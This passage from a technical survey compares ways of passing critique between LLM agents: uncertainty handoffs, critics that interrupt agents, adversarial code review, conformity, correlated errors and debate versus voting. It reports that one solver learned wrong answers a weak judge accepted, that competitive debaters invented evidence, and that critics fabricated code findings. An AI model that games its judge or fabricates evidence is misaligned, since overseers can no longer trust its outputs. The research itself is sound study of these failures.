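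### Confidence laundering

MASCAL represents the sender's uncertainty as one number. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one number is often not enough, and that most handoffs don't include even that.

Agents usually pass on an output such as a search query, a completed form or a finished answer. Suppose an agent is choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query both times. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is about 0.3 bits in the first case and 1.6 bits in the second, but the next agent receives the same query and can't tell the two cases apart.

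Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering, because a near-guess becomes a well-formed query or a fluent answer and the next agent trusts it too much. In one of their examples, an agent has to find where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. Its search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but it passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The next agent therefore has no reason to suspect that the question was ambiguous. The whisper pipeline could hide a doubt in the same way if its second agent settled an uncertain point in the rewrite and didn't mention it in the note.

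The argument shows that an agent can't recover the sender's doubt from the query alone. But a receiver often has other evidence, and it mainly needs to judge whether the answer is right. The sender's confidence is an imperfect guide to that. The argument also doesn't show that sending the doubt requires a special method, since attaching "36%" to the second query would distinguish it from the first.

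The right response to a doubt depends on the reason for it. An ambiguous question calls for clarification and thin evidence calls for another search, but both might come with a confidence of 40%. A written explanation can distinguish them, but it depends on phrasing and includes only some of the sender's doubts. Shi and colleagues therefore propose passing on part of the sending model's internal state, the numbers it computes while generating text. Software could convert these into a few extra vectors in the receiver's input, or pass some of the sender's activations directly.

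In the main experiment, the researchers had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions using web search. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and labelled the model uncertain if the answers were spread over many meanings. They then tested how well a classifier could recover this label from four kinds of handoff.

| What the classifier received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
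| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal representation | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal representation clearly preserved the most information about the sender's uncertainty. But the experiment didn't test whether it helped a receiver make better decisions, which a developer would need to know. The accuracy figures may also be less impressive than they look. In a related analysis, Shi and colleagues labelled the model highly uncertain on 77% to 82% of questions, depending on difficulty. If the classifier's test set had a similar balance, always guessing "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as using the classifier on the written description.

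The experiment also partly supports readable notes. The written description closed about two-thirds of the AUROC gap between the bare answer and the internal representation, while the numerical score closed only about a fifth. Shi and colleagues accept that scores and written reasons are adequate when a doubt is simple or easy to put into words, as doubts about dates and names usually are.

Readable notes are also the only option in many systems. An internal carrier works only if the system has access to the models' internals, which providers of proprietary models rarely allow, and if the receiver can interpret the sender's representations. Agents from different companies that communicate through the Open Floor Protocol will usually meet neither condition. People also can't audit activations by reading them, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary where people need to inspect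 the handoff.

For most review pipelines, the best available encoding is therefore probably a short list of possibilities with a probability attached to a clearly stated claim. For the bridge, it might read:

> "Opened on 27 May 1937" may give the wrong day, because pedestrians first crossed on 27 May and cars on 28 May. I think there is a 60% chance that the draft means cars. I wrote this without seeing other reviews.

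The receiver learns from the last sentence that the reviewer isn't just repeating an earlier note. That doesn't make two reviews independent, because two copies of the same model can make the same mistake without seeing each other's work.

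## When does a critique make the result worse?

Critique makes the result worse when it damages more good texts than it fixes faulty ones. This can happen even if most of the reviewer's objections are correct.

Suppose 30% of drafts are faulty. The reviewer flags 80% of the faulty drafts, and the reviser manages to fix a quarter of those. The reviewer also flags 20% of the sound drafts, and the reviser spoils half of those:

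gain = 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.06

loss = 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.07

Out of 1,000 drafts, the review step fixes 60 faulty ones and spoils 70 sound ones, so the share of sound drafts falls from 70% to 69%. This happens even though 240 of the reviewer's 380 flags (63%) are correct. Halving the false alarms would turn the loss into a gain of 2.5 points. But even a reviewer that flagged every faulty draft and no sound ones would add only 7.5 points, because the reviser would still fix only a quarter of the faulty drafts.

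Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use a shorter version of this formula for critics that interrupt an agent while it works:

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Here p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, r is the share of those failed runs that succeed with it, and d is the share of successful runs that fail with it. In the example, r is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and d is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The critic helps only if p is above d / (r + d), which is one third in this example. The same reviewer and reviser would lower the success rate by 1 point for a writer that fails 30% of the time and raise it by 2 points for one that fails 40% of the time.

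The formula holds for any pair of success rates. A developer can use it to predict results on new tasks only by assuming that r and d will stay the same. Both values also partly reflect chance, as in any comparison of two runs.

### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict, at each step of an agent's work, whether the run would fail. It separated failing runs from successful ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and warned the agent to reconsider, without giving a reason.

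The researchers tested four variants: each of the two interventions, with and without a correction to the critic's calibration. The tasks were 100 questions that require several facts (HotPotQA), 30 assistant tasks such as web research (GAIA), and 202 chores in a simulated house (ALFWorld). The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without the critic, then the range across the four variants.

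| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0 → 49.7–54.7 | 70.3 → 66.7–70.3 | 64.0 → 34.7–38.5 |
| GAIA | 18.9 → 8.9–14.5 | 34.4 → 23.3–31.1 | 46.7 → 12.2–16.7 |
| ALFWorld | 5.8 → 6.9–8.6 | 14.7 → 13.4–15.8 | 16.1 → 15.3–16.6 |

No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The effect ranged from no change for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA to losses of 26 points or more for MiniMax-M2.1. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, by at most 2.8 points. Agents there fail more than five times in six, so they have few successes to lose.

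A critic with a high AUROC can still cause this harm, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how often it raises a false alarm. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed only 42 on its own but got three or more interventions on 78. The critic must therefore have interrupted it at least three times on at least 36 questions it could answer alone.

The AUROC may also reflect task difficulty, because a critic can score well by recognising hard tasks even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends a similar comparison and says developers should judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

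In every loss Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps without intervention. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen answered "Gweilo" at once, but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English term. MiniMax often kept changing course until it ran out of steps, which raised its share of unanswered HotPotQA questions from 3.3% to 46.1%.

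In the same comparison, Qwen scored 51.0% on HotPotQA with the critic and 49.0% when it was interrupted at random just as often. So most of the harm probably came from the interruption itself. A note on a finished draft should be less disruptive, since the reviser still has the draft and isn't in the middle of a search. But the reviser can abandon a right answer because the critic questioned it.

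Adding an explanation didn't reliably help. Qwen scored 49.7% on HotPotQA with the bare warning and 54.0% with an explanation, still below its original 57.0%. MiniMax fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. In this test, the critic supplied only a probability and the agent's own model wrote the explanation, so the explanation was a guess at what might be wrong. The test is therefore of little use for judging reasons based on evidence, but it supports letting a reviewer leave the reason field empty.

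An explanation can also reinforce a mistake by repeating it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models with a failed tool call in their prompt reproduced it exactly in 19% of their next calls, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came simply from having the call in the prompt. A reviser already has the faulty sentence, so quoting it in a note probably adds less risk, but a weak reviser might still copy the quotation.

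### Testing the critic on fifty tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. In their pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, the failure rate was 89%, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. For the critic to help, the failure rate had to exceed 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. They therefore predicted a gain, and they found one on the full set of 202 tasks.

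The 50-task pilot is too small to detect modest effects. In the set of 100 HotPotQA questions, 18 tasks changed outcome with the critic, 11 of them disruptions and 7 recoveries. At that rate, 9 of 50 tasks would change, and the net change in successes would have a standard error of about √9 = 3 tasks, or 6 percentage points. The pilot can therefore detect a collapse like MiniMax's but not a 3-point loss. Its estimate of the disruption rate is especially rough when the agent rarely succeeds, since an 11% success rate gives only five or six successes per 50 runs. Vasudev and colleagues accordingly present the test mainly as a way to find out when not to intervene.

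They also suggest letting the agent finish and choosing between complete attempts. On HotPotQA, always picking the better of two runs would add 7 to 11 points, while intervening only in runs that were going to fail would add 4 to 8. A review pipeline could do the equivalent by keeping the original draft and having a final step choose between it and the revision. That step needs a good judge, though. When only one of two runs had succeeded, choosing by the critic's scores gave the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

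### A reviewer and a critic of the reviewer

Another way to reduce false alarms is to have another agent check the review. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a system with three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A coder writes a program, a reviewer lists its faults, and a critic checks the list for false findings and omissions. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds while the code stays fixed. When they agree on a list of faults, the coder revises the program and the process starts again.

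Qiu and Gill compared this design with simpler ones on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They then tested the reviewer and critic alone on 100 real code changes from SWE-PRBench, where GPT-5.2 matched the comments against those of human reviewers. The F1 score combines the share of a method's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments the method finds, and a perfect score is 1.

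| Method | Problems solved | Code-review F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 77% | – |
| Coder criticises its own work | 77% | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 0.503 |
| MARS: three independent reviewers and a fourth who combines their reviews | 82% | 0.501 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 0.457 |
| Adversarial Review with typed disagreement | – | 0.533 |

Adversarial Review solved the most programming problems, about five more than MARS and ten more than the coder alone. It also did best on 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, resolving 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the coder alone. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the coder alone. In one SWE-bench issue, the critic corrected the reviewer and the coder then fixed the cause of the fault, while the other methods patched only the symptom.

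In code review, a reviewer and a critic who exchanged messages did worse than a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill attribute this to false consensus, which is agreement without sufficient evidence, and describe two cases. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three hedged concerns. The critic accepted all of them and added a speculative bug of its own, and the judge marked three of the resulting five comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill confirmed was sound. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the review left out the real bug. MARS, whose reviewers never see each other's work, caught it.

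A speculative finding can do more damage once another agent acts on it. In one SWE-bench issue, the reviewer's feedback included a question about what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the critic didn't flag the question as out of scope. The coder then made extra changes, and its patch failed. Qiu and Gill attribute the failure to those changes, because the coder working alone had written a shorter patch that passed.

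### Making disagreement explicit

Qiu and Gill's remedy changes only the prompts. The critic must choose one of three verdicts: agreement, disagreement that cites contradicting code, or disagreement based on a concern it can't yet support. If the critic cites code, the reviewer must revise or drop the finding. If the critic has only a concern, the reviewer must find code that confirms or refutes the bug, and can no longer resolve the disagreement just by expressing confidence.

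The new prompts raised the F1 score from 0.457 to 0.533, the best of the methods tested but only 0.03 above two independent reviewers. The improvement is encouraging but probably overstated, because Qiu and Gill tested the prompts on the same 100 code changes in which they had found the failures. They also changed several instructions at once, so the typed verdicts may not account for all of the improvement.

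The new prompts seem better at preventing dropped concerns than weak findings. The reviewer must now incorporate any missed bug the critic adds, which would have kept the sound concern but also let in the critic's speculative bug in the other case. The reviewer must also keep a hedged finding if the critic simply agrees with it. A stricter rule would require a citation for every finding, even when the agents agree, but reviewers would then lose some real problems that are hard to support with a citation, such as a missing feature.

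### Conformity

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes false consensus to two causes: agents adopt each other's conclusions, or they share a model and make the same mistake from the start. Both could have occurred in Adversarial Review. The critic's change of position looks like the first, because it had found the bug before it dropped the concern.

Confidence without evidence can have this effect on models more generally. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models conformed more when more peers agreed and when those peers sounded confident. A model's own uncertainty also predicted conformity. In another experiment the paper describes, all eleven models tested conformed to some extent, though larger models were more independent.

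Models are also more likely to adopt a wrong answer when its source is labelled as part of their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers were unlabelled, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even meaningless labels had an effect, with models in "Group Blue" switching only 4.2% of the time when the peers were from "Group Green".

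Adding one peer with the right answer didn't reduce conformity as it does in people. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the seven wrong peers were from the model's own group and the one correct peer was an outsider. Asking models to reason before answering, however, halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels.

A developer could therefore leave the sender's identity out of the note and let the receiver reason. But these peers were always wrong, so a model that ignored all of them would have looked ideal. A label that makes a receiver reject more bad notes may make it reject more good ones too. The test also used seven peers giving bare answers, which is quite different from one reviewer giving a reason.

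### Errors that reviewers share

Reviewers that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

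Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of independent reviewers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If n reviewers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Some of the models' errors may be fair disagreements, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

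Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models chose correctly about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula, two such reviewers are worth about 1.3 independent ones. A receiver that treats their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence will count much of the same evidence twice.

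Using a different model family therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues found no extra error correlation within families in one dataset, but a good deal in another. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independence, because the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. However, a more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models alone were equivalent to 1.4 and were right 93.3% of the time.

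In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, offered no advantage over a second review by Opus. Song also couldn't fully verify the same-model reviews, because those records lacked the raw output.

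Song's reviewers did not see each other's findings, and the extra coverage came from combining their separate reviews. This supports sending several notes to one reviser more than it supports passing a note from reviewer to reviewer. The combined reviews also include each reviewer's false alarms, so the reviser still has to reject them.

### Can a better receiver filter bad notes?

Some evidence suggests that a strong receiver will ignore bad critique. Larger models conformed less in the 2025 experiment, and reasoning reduced conformity further. In the recall study, receivers adopted the incoming stance less often when it came from a different model.

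But a stronger system also produces more good drafts that revision can spoil. If only 10% of drafts are faulty, and the other rates in the opening example stay the same, the gain shrinks to 2 points and the loss grows to 9. To break even, the reviser could spoil only about one in nine of the wrongly flagged drafts, instead of one in two. More capable reviewers might help by raising fewer false alarms, but that isn't guaranteed.

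More capable models also don't reliably keep their correct answers under critique. MiniMax-M2.1 is much larger than Qwen-3-8B, yet the same warnings hurt it far more. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers, while weaker models abandoned none. Critique of the model's reasoning overturned few correct answers. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a strong receiver is better at keeping a correct answer when it gets a specific objection than when it gets a vague expression of doubt.

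Notes are hardest to filter out when they are based on an error the receiver shares. A strong receiver will probably reject a note that places the Golden Gate Bridge in San Diego. It is less likely to reject a plausible mistake that it would have made itself, and the work on correlated errors suggests that accurate models share more of these mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge made errors on the same cases, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained little.

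Filtering such notes requires a check that doesn't depend on the receiver's opinion. In training, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a weak critic's note only if the strong model's revised answer is correct and the note passes a quality check. A deployed system rarely has the correct answer, but it can sometimes run a test or open a source. For a disputed opening date, checking the District's page would be more useful than asking a third model.

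## How does it compare with debate?

Debate allows a reply to the reviewer's critique before the reviser acts on it, which a one-way handoff does not. But in most experiments that measure each step separately, nearly all the benefit comes from the first critique or exchange, and more discussion adds little or does harm. Researchers use "debate" for two quite different procedures, and the evidence for each is different.

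### Two kinds of debate

Du and colleagues proposed the first kind in 2023 as a way for models to reach better answers together. As Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) describe it in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, several agents first answer a question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning alongside its own and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, software returns the most common final answer.

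Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the second kind in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. They hoped that a judge who couldn't check one model's answer alone could do so with the other model looking for its faults.

Suppose again that a draft says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1932. In a one-way handoff, a reviewer notes that construction began only in 1933, and a reviser changes the year. In an answer exchange, three agents each say when the bridge opened. If two say 1937 and one says 1932, a vote gives the right year without discussion. Exchanging answers improves on the vote only if most of the agents start out wrong and the one that knows the construction date persuades at least one of the others. In a judged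 debate, one model has to defend 1932 and another has to defend 1937. The model defending 1937 cites the construction date, the other disputes it, and a judge picks a year.

| | One-way handoff | Answer exchange | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the original text | The reviewer, and the reviser if the message includes it | Every agent sees the question; there may be no draft | Both debaters, but the judge only in some designs |
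| Who may reply | Nobody | Every agent, in each later round | Both debaters |
| Who gains by finding faults | Nobody, unless the developer trains the reviewer | Nobody | Each debater, by winning over the judge |
| What the final decider reads | The text and the note | Only the final answers, which software counts | The arguments on both sides |
| Model calls | 2 | 9, with three agents and three rounds | 7, with three turns each and one verdict |

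In most experiments with judged debate, the prompt only instructs the debaters to win. They receive a reward only if the developer trains them on the judge's verdicts.

### Answer exchange against voting

An answer exchange combines several answers with a discussion, so a fair test has to compare it with a vote among agents that never talk. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison with five agents on seven benchmarks. The vote scored higher than the best of three debate designs with both models below, even though it used fewer model calls. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate design 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

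The Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate design scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both scored about 73%. Llama's vote stayed about 2 points ahead even without arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a weight on each possible answer, and assume that the agent adds one unit to an answer's weight each time a peer gives that answer. Its belief in the right answer then becomes

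p = (α₁ + c₁) / (Σα + Σc)

where α₁ is the old weight on the right answer, c₁ is the number of peers who gave it, and the sums cover all the answers. Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 2 on 1937 and 1 on 1932, so that it says 1937 two times in three. An agent that hears from three peers will, on average, hear 1937 twice and 1932 once. Its belief becomes (2 + 2) / (3 + 3), which is still two-thirds. One discussion may push the belief up and another may push it down, but the average change is zero. A majority vote among three such agents, by contrast, is right about 74% of the time.

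The model assumes that agents count their peers' answers and ignore their reasons. The theorem therefore shows how little discussion can achieve when agents mostly go by how many peers gave each answer. It is not an argument against reasoned critique, such as a note about the construction date, which is meant to persuade by the reason it gives.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used 23 open models to compare three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine separate attempts, so both methods generated nine answers. Over four tasks, single agents averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because every agent rereads the others' answers in each round.

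Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had silently overflowed some models' context windows. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before this was corrected and matched it afterward, so any earlier studies with the same fault may have underrated debate. A 200-word note is much less likely to overflow a context window.

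Debate sometimes beats voting when both use the same number of model calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) had models infer unstated attributes of products and allowed each method ten calls. Two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, and a vote among ten attempts scored 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average, because many wins on some questions were offset by losses on others. A system that could predict which questions benefit from debate might therefore gain more than these averages suggest.

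### When discussion lowers accuracy

Wynn and colleagues found more harm from debate. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after discussion. On the academic questions of MMLU, seven did worse, and a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On grade-school mathematics, six of the ten improved. Many of the changes were a point or two, which is within the margin of error, but the larger losses exceeded it.

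Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it, which is the position of a lone reviewer who has found a real error. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce these changes.

Ferreira and colleagues, however, found that corrections outnumbered harmful changes. The studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Scoring errors could also explain some of it. Ferreira and colleagues observed that debaters often quote a peer's answer before giving their own, so software that reads the first answer in a response will score some responses wrongly. Both studies used small or older models, partly because current models already score so highly on these benchmarks that discussion can't improve their results much.

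### Debate before a judge

Early experiments with judged debate often hid a source text from the judge, so the debaters could help just by quoting it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help when only the debaters could read the passage. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the judges see everything, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

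These experiments often include a baseline called consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer and nobody objects. It resembles a one-way note, except that experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A strong reviewer's uncontested reason could do similar harm when the reviewer is wrong.

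Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran the experiment closest to a review pipeline. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The judge could see the full problem and solution. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

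The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
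| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. Because these problems occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more. A developer can check for both before adding a critic.

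Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and one critique. In the three pairs where debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict as before 94% to 99% of the time, and its score didn't measurably change. This is the best evidence that a single critique can work as well as a debate. *MADRAG* (2026) similarly found that a second round of argument in essay scoring sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores.

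The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing faults. A proposer's rebuttal can't reveal a fault the critic missed, so the rebuttals had little to correct. They might have helped more if the critics had raised many false alarms. The judge also only had to accept or reject a solution, which is simpler than revising a text.

The benefit of a full debate depends on who is judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single consultant was about 50%. Among model judges that were not prompted to hold a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%,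 a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Weak judges may do better when the experts settle their differences first instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but lost by 2.8 and 3.7 points with stronger ones. The paper suggests that stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict. Similarly, a weak reviser might do better with one agreed note, and a strong one with both the objection and the reply.

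### Rewards for winning and for agreeing

Debaters have a reason to mislead the judge if they are trying to win, and to drop valid objections if they are trying to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of debate with a collaborative design. The task was close to review: agents looked for errors in text written by GPT-4. The collaborative prompt tells debaters to add missing evidence, concede good points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. It also requires quotations, which software checks against the text. The agents debate only if their first verdicts differ.

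The main measure, F2, penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the better single agent scored 81.0, collaborative debate 83.5, consensus-seeking debate 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. Competing debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence, while those seeking consensus repeated each other's arguments. The false consensus in Adversarial Review developed in a similar way. When GPT-4o mini was paired with the weaker Mistral Small, even collaborative debate scored 79.4, below GPT-4o mini alone.

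The collaborative design's advantage is probably smaller where false alarms matter more. In a separate single run with the same GPT-4o mini and Llama pair, it beat the better single agent by 4.1 points on F2 but only 1.4 on F1, which weighs false alarms and misses equally. Still, much of what distinguishes this design could go into a one-way note, including the checked quotation and the reviewer's search for weaknesses in its own claim.

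In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded the critic for winning. They trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its answer, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the solver increasingly produced wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy declined less as training continued.

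This worked only because the researchers limited the critic's length. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, whether or not the solution was wrong. They settled on caps of up to 150 words, fewer than the 200 that Gosmar and Dahl allow for a whisper's explanation. When they made the judge even weaker, letting the solver rebut the critic made up for it. This result differs from Elasky and colleagues', perhaps because a critic rewarded for winning raises more false objections for the solver to expose.

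### Error reports during the work

*ExComm* (2026) sends structured error reports to agents while they work on a problem. Four agents work separately with tools such as a code interpreter or web search, and each keeps a list of its beliefs. After each step, a central checker looks for contradictions between the lists and uses tools to settle them. It then sends a report only to the agents involved. The report contains each agent's claim, the claim the checker judges correct and a justification. The agents can't argue with the checker, so this is closer to a handoff than a debate.

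The method relies on agents making different mistakes. Of the agents' errors, 67% to 72% contradicted something another agent believed, while 6% to 14% were shared. The shared errors produce no contradiction for the checker to find.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ExComm averaged 46.2% on competition mathematics and assistant tasks. Agents that exchanged their progress in an adapted form of debate averaged 41.0%, and agents that worked alone and then voted averaged 39.8%. But ExComm also prompts agents to try different plans when theirs become too similar, which the debate method did not do.

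In tests that added ExComm's components one at a time, the error reports raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 65.3% to 71.4%, and the instructions to vary plans raised it further to 72.5%. On the hardest assistant tasks, the reports raised accuracy only from 9.0% to 9.3%, while the instructions raised it to 14.8%. The reports seem useful in mathematics, but they don't explain ExComm's lead on those assistant tasks.

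The agents did better when they kept their original belief alongside the checker's correction than when the correction replaced it. The difference was 3.1 points on AIME, about one problem in 30, and 1.3 points on the assistant tasks. This is modest evidence for attaching a critique to the text instead of sending only a corrected version.

### When to allow a reply

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of structured one-way notes and debate using the same reviewers, texts and budget. Elasky and colleagues come closest by removing the rebuttals from a debate, but their critiques weren't divided into fields and no reviser acted on them. ExComm's reports do have fields, but the system it compares with debate also includes instructions to vary plans and a checker with tools.

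A reply is most valuable when the reviewer is wrong. In the earlier example, a reviewer wrongly objects to 27 May 1937 as the bridge's opening date. The writer could reply that pedestrians crossed a day before cars, and the reviser would probably keep the date. But the writer might concede at once. A reply can also make a reviewer withdraw a valid objection, as happened in Adversarial Review.

Whether replies help overall depends on how many of the objections are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the review step fixed 60 of the 240 faulty drafts it flagged and spoiled 70 of the 140 sound ones. Suppose that replies expose half of the false objections but also make the reviewer withdraw a tenth of the correct ones. The system then spoils 35 fewer drafts and fixes 6 fewer, so a net loss of 10 becomes a net gain of 19. If the reviewer had flagged only 14 sound drafts, the same replies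 would prevent 3.5 spoiled drafts but lose 6 fixes. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure them, but they show why replies can help when a reviewer flags many sound drafts and do harm when it flags few.

For most pipelines, a sensible compromise is for the reviewer to send a one-way note by default, with one reply allowed when the writer can cite evidence against the note. The reviser should then read the draft, the note and the reply together, and the two agents need not agree. This adds one call to ask the writer for a reply, and an auditor has two short messages to read instead of a long transcript.

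## How does it compare with critique-and-revise methods, and does training help?

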